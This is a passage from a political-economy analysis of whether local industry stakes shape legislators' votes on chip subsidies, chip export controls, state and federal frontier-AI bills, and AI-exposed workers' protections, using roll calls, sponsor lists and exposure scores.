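Ohio accounts for nearly all of the apparent effect. Two thirds of its Republicans voted for the subsidies, compared with 16 of the other 199 House Republicans, or 8%. Republicans from Arizona, Idaho, Oregon and Texas, the states with the most to gain, were slightly less likely to vote yes, at 2 of 31, or 6%.

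Individual districts don't show a consistent effect either. Troy Balderson, whose district included the Intel site, voted yes and called the bill a "once-in-a-lifetime investment in Ohio", according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers split on chips bill*. John Carter, a Texas Republican, voted no even though Samsung had promised a $17 billion plant in Taylor, in his district. The Texas Tribune reported that the state's Republican governor and House speaker both supported the bill, so Carter could have cited them if he had wanted to defy the party's leaders in Washington.

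Texas's two Republican senators also disagreed on the subsidies. John Cornyn helped lead the effort to pass them, while Ted Cruz voted against them. Cruz said he favored using the tax code to encourage chip factories but thought direct payments to huge companies invited "cronyism and corruption". Both senators represent the same state, so its stake in chip plants can't explain their disagreement.

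Ohio may have differed because its plant was so new. Intel was about to bring a large chip industry to a state that had hardly any, and in June it had postponed its groundbreaking ceremony while the subsidies were stalled in Congress, so legislators could see what the state might lose if the bill failed. But Samsung's plant in Taylor and TSMC's in Phoenix were also new and expected federal money. Ohio also had a retiring Republican senator, Rob Portman, who supported the bill, and fewer hard-liners in its House delegation than Texas or Arizona. Since all eight votes come from one state, they are not enough to tell which of these factors mattered.

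Nine of the 24 Republicans also had little to fear from their party, since seven were not running again and two had already lost primaries. Six of the other 15 were from Ohio. As David Joyce of Ohio pointed out, the bill did not need any Republican votes in the House, so defying party leaders did not affect whether it passed. Joyce said he supported the bill mainly for national security, but he also mentioned the investments in Ohio.

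Some local stakes do not appear in any list of plants from July 2022. During the debate, Katko said the bill could bring "transformational investments to my district in central New York". Ten weeks later, Micron chose a site near Syracuse in his district. A researcher using plants announced by the day of the vote would count Katko as having no stake. Treating the Micron plant as existing at the time of the vote would also be wrong, because Micron chose the site after Congress had approved the money.

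Companies that use chips also had a stake, because a chip shortage had at times shut down some factories, including the Kia plant in West Point, Georgia. Drew Ferguson, a Republican from West Point, voted against the subsidies. But cheaper or more reliable chips would have helped carmakers everywhere, so Kia had less reason to lobby him than a chip maker expecting a subsidy did.

### Speeding up the plants

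Republicans were much more willing to help chip plants when the help meant less regulation. Federal money can trigger an environmental review, which can delay construction. In September 2024 the House passed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted some subsidized chip projects from these reviews, including those that started construction by the end of 2024 and those whose federal grants covered no more than a tenth of the cost.

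The House passed the bill 257–125, two more votes than the two-thirds majority its procedure required. Republicans voted 178–13 for it and Democrats 112–79 against, according to Congress Docket's *On Motion to Suspend the Rules and Pass*. President Biden signed it.

Most Republicans thus opposed the subsidies in 2022 but later supported making it easier to build the subsidized plants. Local stakes cannot explain this change for members without plants. Republicans generally want fewer environmental reviews, and by 2024 the subsidies were already law. Cruz, who had voted against the subsidies, was one of the bill's main Senate sponsors, along with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Texas's chip industry may well have influenced Cruz, but the help he backed for it fit his views on government.

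The Democratic votes would make a better test than the Republican ones because Democrats were so divided. If chip plants affected votes, Democrats from places with a plant should have voted yes more often than equally liberal Democrats from elsewhere. A study would need to account for each member's record on environmental bills, since many of the 112 opponents would probably have voted against any bill that weakened environmental reviews.

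### Why the chip tax credit grew

The budget law of July 2025 raised the tax credit for chip plants from 25% to 35% of the investment and ended or cut back most credits for clean energy. Both kinds of credit supported factories in Republican districts. If local stakes alone had decided the outcome, the clean energy credits should have fared at least as well, because companies had spread clean energy investment over many more Republican districts.

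Republicans had several reasons to treat the chip credit and the clean energy credits differently. The chip credit came from a law that 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans had supported, so they could keep it without defending a Democratic achievement. Republicans also saw chips as a matter of national security. Thomas writes that worries about relying on Asian factories and the prospect of billions of dollars of investment in states such as Texas and Ohio helped persuade them to accept subsidies in the first place. The clean energy credits were also far larger in total, so cutting them freed much more money for the tax cuts Republicans wanted.

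Republicans also found a tax credit easier to accept than grants, as Cruz's explanation of his 2022 vote suggests. President Trump attacked the CHIPS Act's grants in 2025 and said tariffs would bring factories to the United States without them.

Local stakes probably mattered most in the committee that wrote the tax provisions. Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, chaired the Senate Finance Committee in 2025. In 2021, he and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and then the committee's chairman, were among the senators who proposed the original chip tax credit. Micron is based in Idaho, and Intel is one of Oregon's largest private employers. Yet Crapo voted against the CHIPS Act in 2022, so a study of roll calls would count him as unaffected by his state's chip industry.

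A committee chair can protect a local industry without changing anyone's floor vote. The clean energy credits had no defender in as strong a position, although some House Republicans on the tax-writing committee represented districts with clean energy projects. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Crapo also shared his party's reasons for preferring chips to wind and solar power.

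The credit covers only plants on which construction begins by the end of 2026. Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* reports that the chip industry's trade association took tax experts to Congress in July 2026 to ask for an extension. John Mannion, a House Democrat from the Syracuse area, has sponsored a bill to expand the credit. He represents the area where Micron is building its New York plant, much as Katko did in 2022.

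### Who gains and loses from export controls

The chip industry largely agreed on subsidies, but export controls divide it. Nvidia and other *chip designers* want to sell AI chips abroad, and most of the factories that make those chips are in Taiwan. *Chip makers* with their own plants, such as Micron, may gain from controls that hold back Chinese competitors. *Toolmakers* sell the machines that chip factories use, and they lose Chinese customers when Congress restricts those sales. *Cloud companies* buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. They benefit when American buyers get chips first but may lose business if they can't rent chips to Chinese customers.

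These interests apply differently to the main bills of 2025 and 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Recorded votes | Likely effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies fill American orders before exporting advanced AI chips | Senate, 77–20, on the whole defense bill | Hurts Nvidia; helps American cloud companies |
| Remote Access Security Act | Apply export controls to renting advanced chips over the internet | House, 369–22 | Limits cloud companies' foreign business |
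| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licenses for some AI chips and block sales of the most advanced ones to China | House committee, 42–2, one "present" | Hurts Nvidia and other designers |
| Chip Security Act | Require ways of tracking exported AI chips to prevent smuggling | House committee, 42–0 | Adds costs for designers |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chip-making tools for China, including those from allied countries | House committee approved it in April 2026 | Helps Micron; costs toolmakers sales |

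Members with a local chip plant have little reason to oppose most of these export control bills on its behalf, because few American plants make the AI chips that Congress wants to restrict. TSMC's plant in Phoenix is an exception, but it would probably lose little if China could not buy its AI chips, because customers are waiting for every one it can make. A local plant can even be a reason to support export controls on chipmaking tools.

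### Nvidia and the nearly unanimous votes

The GAIN AI Act shows how little a roll call can reveal about senators' positions on chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it, and the Senate added it to the annual defense bill in October 2025 in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes as noncontroversial. The Senate then passed the defense bill 77–20, so no senator had to take a position on chips alone.

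Nvidia opposed the provision, and negotiators removed it before the defense bill became law (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The White House also supported Nvidia. The company prevailed even though it has few factory workers of its own, and Banks persisted even though his state expects a plant that will package memory for AI chips, and neither fact suggests that local jobs decided the matter.

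In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act over the objections of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia cast the only two no votes, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present". He wanted changes to keep congressional review from delaying chip production, which is at least consistent with the interests of California's chip designers. Warren Davidson of Ohio, who had voted against the CHIPS Act, defended the bill and accused corporate lobbyists of spreading lies about it, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

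McCormick then became an original cosponsor of the MATCH Act in April. Opposing limits on chip sales is consistent with supporting limits on chipmaking tools, since some people argue that China will remain dependent on American technology if it can buy chips but not make them. A scale that ranked members from "for" to "against" export controls would misplace him.

### Did members from chip states vote differently?

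The House vote on the Remote Access Security Act is the only one of these votes that included the whole House and concerned only chips. Briefly's *Congress votes to close China cloud chip export loophole* explains that the act would treat some forms of remote access to controlled chips like exports of the chips themselves. All 22 opponents were Republicans, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists them. Three were from Arizona (Andy Biggs, Eli Crane and Paul Gosar) and three from Texas (Michael Cloud, Chip Roy and Keith Self). No member from Idaho, New York, Ohio or Oregon voted no.

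Opponents of the chip bill probably objected more because of ideology than because of factories in Phoenix or Austin. Half of Arizona's six Republicans opposed it, compared with about one in ten of the Republicans from other states who voted. But a few minutes later, the House voted on an unrelated bill to extend tariff-free treatment for certain African goods. All six opponents of the chip bill from Arizona and Texas voted against that bill too, as did 14 of the other 16. These members vote against many bills that their party's leaders bring to the floor.

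Most members from the six chip states therefore voted like everyone else. They may still have had a local stake in export controls generally, because this bill concerned cloud services and would have affected chip plants very little.

### Micron and the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act gives the best evidence that a local chip plant can influence a member's position on export controls. The bill would restrict the tools that CXMT and YMTC can buy. These two Chinese companies are growing quickly and compete with Micron, the only large American maker of memory chips. Freifeld reports in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* that people familiar with the matter described Micron as a driving force behind the bill. Micron's chief executive met members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in the weeks before the House committee's vote.

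Two of the bill's four leading senators, Jim Risch of Idaho and Schumer of New York, came from Micron's home states. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Risch on the importance of keeping "Idaho and America" at the forefront of chip technology. The other two, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Andy Kim of New Jersey, had no comparable plant in their states.

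Michael Baumgartner, from eastern Washington, was the lead sponsor in the House. His office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) names ten original cosponsors, three of them from New York: Mannion, Josh Riley and Mike Lawler. New York has 6% of House seats, so ten members drawn at random would include three or more New Yorkers about one time in 60. Mannion has the clearest local stake of the three, and he said the bill would protect jobs as well as technology.

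All three held competitive seats, which fits the finding from trade votes that members in close races respond more to local interests. But other explanations are possible. Lawler sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, so he may have joined because he regularly works on export controls. Risch chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Schumer has worked on competition with China for years.

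None of the ten cosponsors came from Arizona, Idaho, Ohio, Oregon or Texas. Idaho's absence is the most surprising because Micron has its headquarters there, but the state has only two House members. The five states have 70 House members, so an average group of ten cosponsors would include one or two of them, and finding none is weak evidence of anything. The number of cosponsors later grew to 28, including 19 Republicans, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The full list would allow a better comparison with members of the same party who did not sign.

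Chip toolmakers should give legislators a local reason to oppose export controls. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, all based in California, lose sales because of the controls and also lobbied on the bill, Freifeld reported. Applied Materials builds many of its machines in Austin, and Lam has large operations in Oregon. Michael McCaul, whose Texas district reaches into the Austin area, nevertheless spoke in favor of the bill at the committee's April meeting, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). He had supported limits on technology sales to China for years and was not running again. The bill also offers American toolmakers a benefit, because it would extend many of the restrictions they already face to their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

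A company can also influence Congress without going through its local representatives. Micron's chief executive met with the committees that would decide on the bill, and most of their members represent places where Micron employs nobody. If Micron persuaded those members to support the bill, a study of district jobs would miss this influence.

### The 2026 defense bill

The AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts may become law without a separate vote in either chamber. In July 2026, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators planned to put all three into the annual defense bill. The House passed its version that month by 219–206, with only six Democrats in favor (listed by MeriTalk). A vote on the final package will therefore mostly reflect members' views on the rest of the bill.

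Republican support for the controls grew in November after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that senators of both parties promised action, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had by then softened the MATCH Act. Companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft had banned that work outright.

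The locations of chip plants and chip jobs hardly changed between the summer and December, so they can't explain why more Republicans came to support the controls. They could still have affected details such as the servicing rules, which matter a lot to a few companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive drafts with the companies' lobbying and the negotiators' home states.

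## Do legislators from technology centers resist AI regulation?

In recorded votes, legislators from technology centers have resisted AI regulation less than one would expect from their local economies. California Democrats from San Francisco and Silicon Valley voted for rules on AI developers at least as often as other Democrats did. The clearest resistance came from members of Congress from the same areas and from California's governor, and it mostly narrowed or delayed the rules.

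California and New York were the first states to enact frontier-model laws, even though California has more to lose than most states if strict rules drive away AI developers and other software companies. These companies pay high salaries, and California relies heavily on income tax from its top earners. Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote California's law, represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The industry's presence can also be a reason to regulate. In a press release from Wiener's office on his first frontier-model bill, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who endorsed it, called California "a natural place for that to start" because the technology took off there.

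### The vote on SB 1047

That first bill was Senate Bill 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered companies that spend $100 million training an AI model or $10 million modifying one, according to Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* explains that these companies would have had to test their models and publish safety protocols to prevent misuse, such as shutting down the electric grid or helping build chemical weapons. The state attorney general could also have sued developers.

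Support shrank as the bill advanced. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly amended it five times and passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the final text 30–9 the next day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists how each member voted. Sorted by party and district, the Assembly split like this:

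| Assembly members | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats from San Francisco, the Peninsula and the San Jose area | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Other Democrats | 39 | 6 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly no matter how many members vote, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no. One of the eight Democrats from the technology districts did not support SB 1047, compared with 15 of the other 54. At least seven of the nine Democrats who did not vote on the bill voted on others that day, so they were at the session.

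Eight members is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a very large effect. If each had been equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of at most one no vote would have been about 1 in 28. A moderate effect is still possible. Democrats from San Francisco and Palo Alto tend to be more liberal than those from Bakersfield or Anaheim, where two of the other Democrats who opposed the bill came from, so they might have been even more favorable to it if they had represented equally liberal places without AI companies. A proper test would compare them with colleagues who have similar ideology scores.

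Evan Low, whose district included Cupertino and Sunnyvale, was the only Assembly member from the technology districts to vote no. He was running that November for an open House seat in Silicon Valley, so he may have paid more attention than usual to what local companies thought. In the Senate, Josh Becker of Menlo Park was the only Democrat among the nine opponents of the final text. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* shows that he had voted for the bill in committee in May.

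The August amendments made the bill milder, so its text doesn't easily explain Becker's change. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. A more likely reason is that companies and politicians in his area had become much more vocal over the summer, though he may simply have found their arguments convincing.

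Neither Becker nor Low opposed AI rules in general. On the day the Assembly voted on SB 1047, it also voted 73–0 for a bill by Becker that requires large AI providers to help people identify AI-generated content. Low voted for it, as did five of the six other Democrats who opposed SB 1047. A bill against sexual deepfakes passed 75–0. This fits the prediction that local technology jobs affect votes on frontier-model bills but not on deepfakes, though we would also expect unanimous votes if local jobs never mattered.

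### The letter from California's members of Congress

Several of California's House Democrats fit the prediction that legislators from technology centers resist AI regulation. On August 15, 2024, eight of them wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047 if it passed. They warned that it could damage the state's innovation economy without a clear benefit to the public. Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco publicly opposed the bill the next day.

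Five of the state's 40 House Democrats represented San Francisco, the Peninsula and most of San Jose. Four of those five were among the nine opponents: Pelosi, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. Only five of the other 35 were opponents. A random draw of nine members from the 40 would include at least four of those five Bay Area members about once in 160 draws.

But state legislators from the same places took the other side. Marc Berman, Palo Alto's Assembly member, voted for the bill, while Eshoo, who represented Palo Alto in Congress, wanted it vetoed. Both of San Francisco's Assembly members voted for it, while Pelosi opposed it. The local economy can't explain these disagreements, because the legislators on each side represented the same cities.

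The signers' committee jobs may explain their position. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Eshoo and three other signers sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles technology. Such members have reason to want Congress to write the rules, and they meet the companies often. They may also have sought those committee seats because of their districts, in which case local stakes still mattered indirectly. The other 31 California House Democrats never had to choose a side, as they would have in a vote.

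### From the veto to SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a clear reference to the state's stake in the industry. His stated objection, however, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a risky setting.

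Taken literally, that objection calls for rules that cover more companies. Yet the law he signed a year later also covers developers based on model size and revenue, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to him than the message suggests.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to propose "workable guardrails", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly criticized SB 1047. The group's final report emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

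The bill became milder again before the final votes. In late August 2025 Wiener was negotiating with technology companies that opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* show what changed:

- An earlier version required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The enacted law has no such requirement.
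- Developers would have had to describe "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. They now have to publish a framework describing how they approach the subject, including their use of industry best practices.
- Earlier versions protected employees who reported that a developer had made misleading statements about its risks. The final summary mentions only specific dangers and violations of the law.

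The law also overrides any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, so developers don't face a separate San Francisco ordinance. The remaining requirements are a fairly small burden for the leading companies. Wiener's office said SB 53 writes into law safety practices that several California developers had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* contrasts the industry's partial support for it with its hostility to SB 1047.

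The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists all eight Democrats from the technology districts as voting yes, including Patrick Ahrens, who had succeeded Low. Four of the seven Assembly Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 were still in the Assembly, and three of them, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, voted for SB 53. So did two Republicans who had voted no on SB 1047. The economies of their districts had hardly changed in a year, so most of the difference must come from SB 53's weaker text, probably together with the sense that Newsom would sign this one.

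The Senate had also passed SB 53 in May, 37–0, with Becker in favor (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). That vote is weak evidence of his view of frontier-model rules, because Wiener didn't add the transparency duties until July.

### New York and Colorado

New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, resembles SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two before they became law, along with a Michigan bill, and found that all three would require major developers to publish safety protocols. It attributed their emphasis on transparency over liability partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

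New York's support for AI regulation is easier to explain than California's. New York City has many technology jobs, but most of the companies covered by the RAISE Act are based in California, so a New York legislator who votes for it mostly burdens another state's employers. The act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores of Manhattan, is a computer scientist who once worked for the software company Palantir. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million.

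Colorado's 2024 consumer-protection law aims to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. According to MultiState, it focuses on businesses that use AI tools, while SB 53 focuses on developers. Governor Jared Polis, who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, talks about a narrower replacement broke down, and legislators postponed the law to June 30, 2026. They revised it in 2026.

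Technology jobs make up a large share of Colorado's economy, but they were only part of the reason for the delay of its AI law. Hospitals, banks and other employers that would have had to comply also objected, and every district has such employers. The fight would probably have been similar in a state with few software companies.

In all three states, a Democratic legislature passed an AI bill and a Democratic governor then pressed to weaken or delay it. This agrees with the Brookings finding that rich, Democratic-leaning states tend to stall AI bills. Local stakes might affect governors more than legislators, because a governor answers for the whole state's budget and employment, while most legislators have no AI developer in their districts. But governors elsewhere have also resisted AI regulation. Ned Lamont of Connecticut, which has a much smaller technology industry than California,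 opposed a broad AI bill in 2024, and it died in the legislature. Governors may just be more cautious than legislators about regulating business.

### Who sponsors frontier-model bills in Congress

In Congress, researchers can study only which legislators sponsor AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals on frontier models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

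| Bill | How it differs | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (D), Massachusetts |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Adam Schiff (D), California |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for unintended harm to others; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Don Beyer (D), Virginia; Sara Jacobs (D), California; Celeste Maloy (R), Utah |

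All four states have an above-average share of workers in technology jobs, contrary to the simple prediction that legislators from technology centers resist AI regulation. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and two of its sponsors have close ties to technology employers. Beyer's district includes Arlington, where Amazon built its second headquarters, and Jacobs, from San Diego, is the granddaughter of Qualcomm's founder.

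Statewide figures can mislead, however. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, represents mountain and desert communities east of Los Angeles, hundreds of miles from Silicon Valley. Maloy's district includes a long stretch of rural Utah. No lead sponsor in the table represents a House district between San Francisco and San Jose, but there are only five such districts out of 435, so a short list could easily include none of them by chance.

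Legislators can also help the industry by sponsoring a frontier-model bill. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. But the California and New York laws place some duties on smaller developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

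According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the FRONTIER Act that followed in July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally not state laws on how people use AI. Representative Jay Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer in San Francisco might well have preferred it to the laws it already faced. Obernolte's office lists sponsors from Florida and Indiana as well as California, Massachusetts and Virginia in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

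None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Counting the July and December sponsors together as supporters of regulation would combine legislators who wanted to replace state rules and legislators who wanted to add to them.

### What the votes can and cannot explain

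One explanation for the Assembly vote is that technology workers don't necessarily agree with their employers. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office said they were even more likely than the general public to support SB 1047. Wiener wrote the bill, so the claim deserves some caution, but more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. If employees did favor the bill, legislators who listened to them had no reason to vote against it.

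The roll call fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well, because districts with many software engineers are also liberal and well educated. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare equally liberal districts, some where engineers live and others where the companies have their offices. Those places overlap so much in the Bay Area that researchers would probably learn more by polling technology workers by district.

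AI developers also disagree about regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so the city's legislators had a large local AI employer on each side. A count of AI jobs in their districts would therefore not show which position local employers favored.

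Companies' positions on regulation also change. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

California and New York also have Democratic majorities and full-time legislatures with large staffs, which can draft a technical bill and work on it for a year or two. The experiment by Schiff and Schiff found that offices in better-staffed legislatures engaged more with information about AI. These traits probably help explain why frontier-model bills start there. Washington State is also Democratic and has Microsoft and Amazon, but its legislature meets for only a few months a year, and it was not among the first three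 states to pass a frontier-model law. Votes within one state can't test these explanations, because its legislators share a staff system and majority party. Comparing states leaves too few cases, and Washington could equally well have held back because of its large technology employers.

The best evidence that regional stakes matter is in the bill drafts, which show California's rules becoming weaker as its companies objected. The Senate's 29–8 vote on SB 53 does not reflect this change, because the yearly outside audits had already been removed. Illinois, where no leading developer has its headquarters, passed a frontier-model law in 2026 that includes such audits. This is what one would expect if having the companies nearby softens the rules. But Illinois legislators acted a year later, when they had two state laws to build on and AI regulation had become more popular, so they might have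 asked for more even if a leading developer had been based in their state.

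## Do legislators protect the industries and workers that AI threatens?

State legislators have protected several groups of workers from AI, including musicians, actors and therapists, all of whom are represented by unions or professional associations. Office clerks are highly exposed to AI and far more numerous, but legislators have done much less for them. No published study appears to have tested whether legislators from highly exposed districts sponsor more bills to protect workers, so the evidence comes from individual bills.

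### How researchers measure exposure

Exposure scores start from the abilities a job requires. A Labor Department database rates 52 abilities, such as oral expression and finger dexterity, by how important each one is to an occupation and how much of it the job demands. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, linked these abilities to ten common uses of AI. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

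Score = sum over abilities of (link to AI × importance × level) ÷ sum over abilities of (importance × level)

Researchers then rescale the scores so that the average occupation gets 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries score highest, and dancers, painters and fitness instructors score lowest. Surgeons and meat slaughterers both need steady hands, but surgeons score much higher because their job also takes a lot of reasoning.

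Newer scores use records of what people do with AI. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) calculated a score for each county from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, giving double weight to uses in which the model completes a task with little human input. Sixty-two of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, including those that contain San Francisco, Seattle and Minneapolis.

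Exposure to AI varies much less across states than across counties. It is roughly 13% to 17% in Massachusetts, New York and California, compared with 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. This narrow range is another reason to measure exposure by district.

### Offices instead of factories

Earlier automation took over routine physical and clerical tasks, so it disrupted small towns in the South and the industrial Midwest more than big cities. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is best at the work of well-paid office employees. According to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, 43% of workers in San Jose, California, could see it change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Nationally, the share averages 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

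Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used the same kind of formula to score occupations' exposure to robots in *How exposed is work to robotics?*. Across 22 job families, the robot ranking was almost the reverse of the AI ranking, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction was the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI, while 62% are in industries with low exposure to robots. The robot scores are an upper bound because they leave out cost, safety rules and the limits of today's machines.

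A short calculation turns these scores into a district score. The table gives Sartor and colleagues' AI and robot scores for five job families, and each family's share of workers in two imaginary districts.

| Job family | AI score | Robot score | Downtown district | Factory district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | 1.19 | −1.03 | 30% | 10% |
| Office and administrative | 0.69 | −0.69 | 30% | 20% |
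| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 | 20% | 20% |
| Transportation | −0.73 | 1.01 | 10% | 20% |
| Production | −0.80 | 0.98 | 10% | 30% |

The downtown district's AI score is 0.30 × 1.19 + 0.30 × 0.69 + 0.20 × 0.12 − 0.10 × 0.73 − 0.10 × 0.80, or about 0.44. The factory district scores about −0.11. The order reverses for robots, with scores of −0.31 downtown and 0.27 in the factory district. The Census Bureau estimates how many people work in broad occupations in each congressional and state legislative district, so researchers could calculate these scores for every legislator's district, though averages for such broad groups hide differences within them.

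The choice of exposure score matters a lot for bills on driverless trucks. Heavy truck drivers rank seventh of 774 occupations in exposure to robots, but transportation workers are well below average in exposure to AI. A study that used only the AI score would classify a district with many truckers as safe.

### Does exposure go with sponsorship?

Denford and colleagues explained the number of AI bills in each state by party, income, age and poverty, but did not include exposure to AI. Their groups of states match the exposure data only in part. New York and California are highly exposed and propose many AI bills. But Nevada, the least exposed state, also has a combination of traits that the study associates with proposing many bills, while Arizona and Georgia, which are among the 15 most exposed states, have combinations associated with proposing few bills that protect individuals.

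Even if exposure to AI had no effect on legislators, those from exposed districts would probably sponsor more AI bills, because exposed places tend to elect Democrats, who introduce most of the bills. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that Democrats also work in more exposed occupations than Republicans do. A useful test would therefore compare legislators within the same party, such as Republicans from suburbs with many office jobs and Republicans from farm country. Exposure could plausibly have an effect, since Owen found that legislators from districts with many jobs that could move overseas were more likely to oppose trade agreements.

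Research on other legislatures gives reason for doubt. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between 2023 and 2026. Conservative and liberal parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity, and radical-left parties were the most likely to want restrictions. Radical-right parties sided with the conservatives, although earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right. Only 2.3% of the proposed responses involved compensating workers. The study did not compare members by constituency, but it suggests parties can ignore their own voters' exposure to automation.

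### Tennessee's musicians and the ELVIS Act

In 2024 Tennessee enacted the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which added voice to the state's existing protections for a person's name, photograph and likeness. The act lets singers take legal action over unauthorized AI imitations of their voices.

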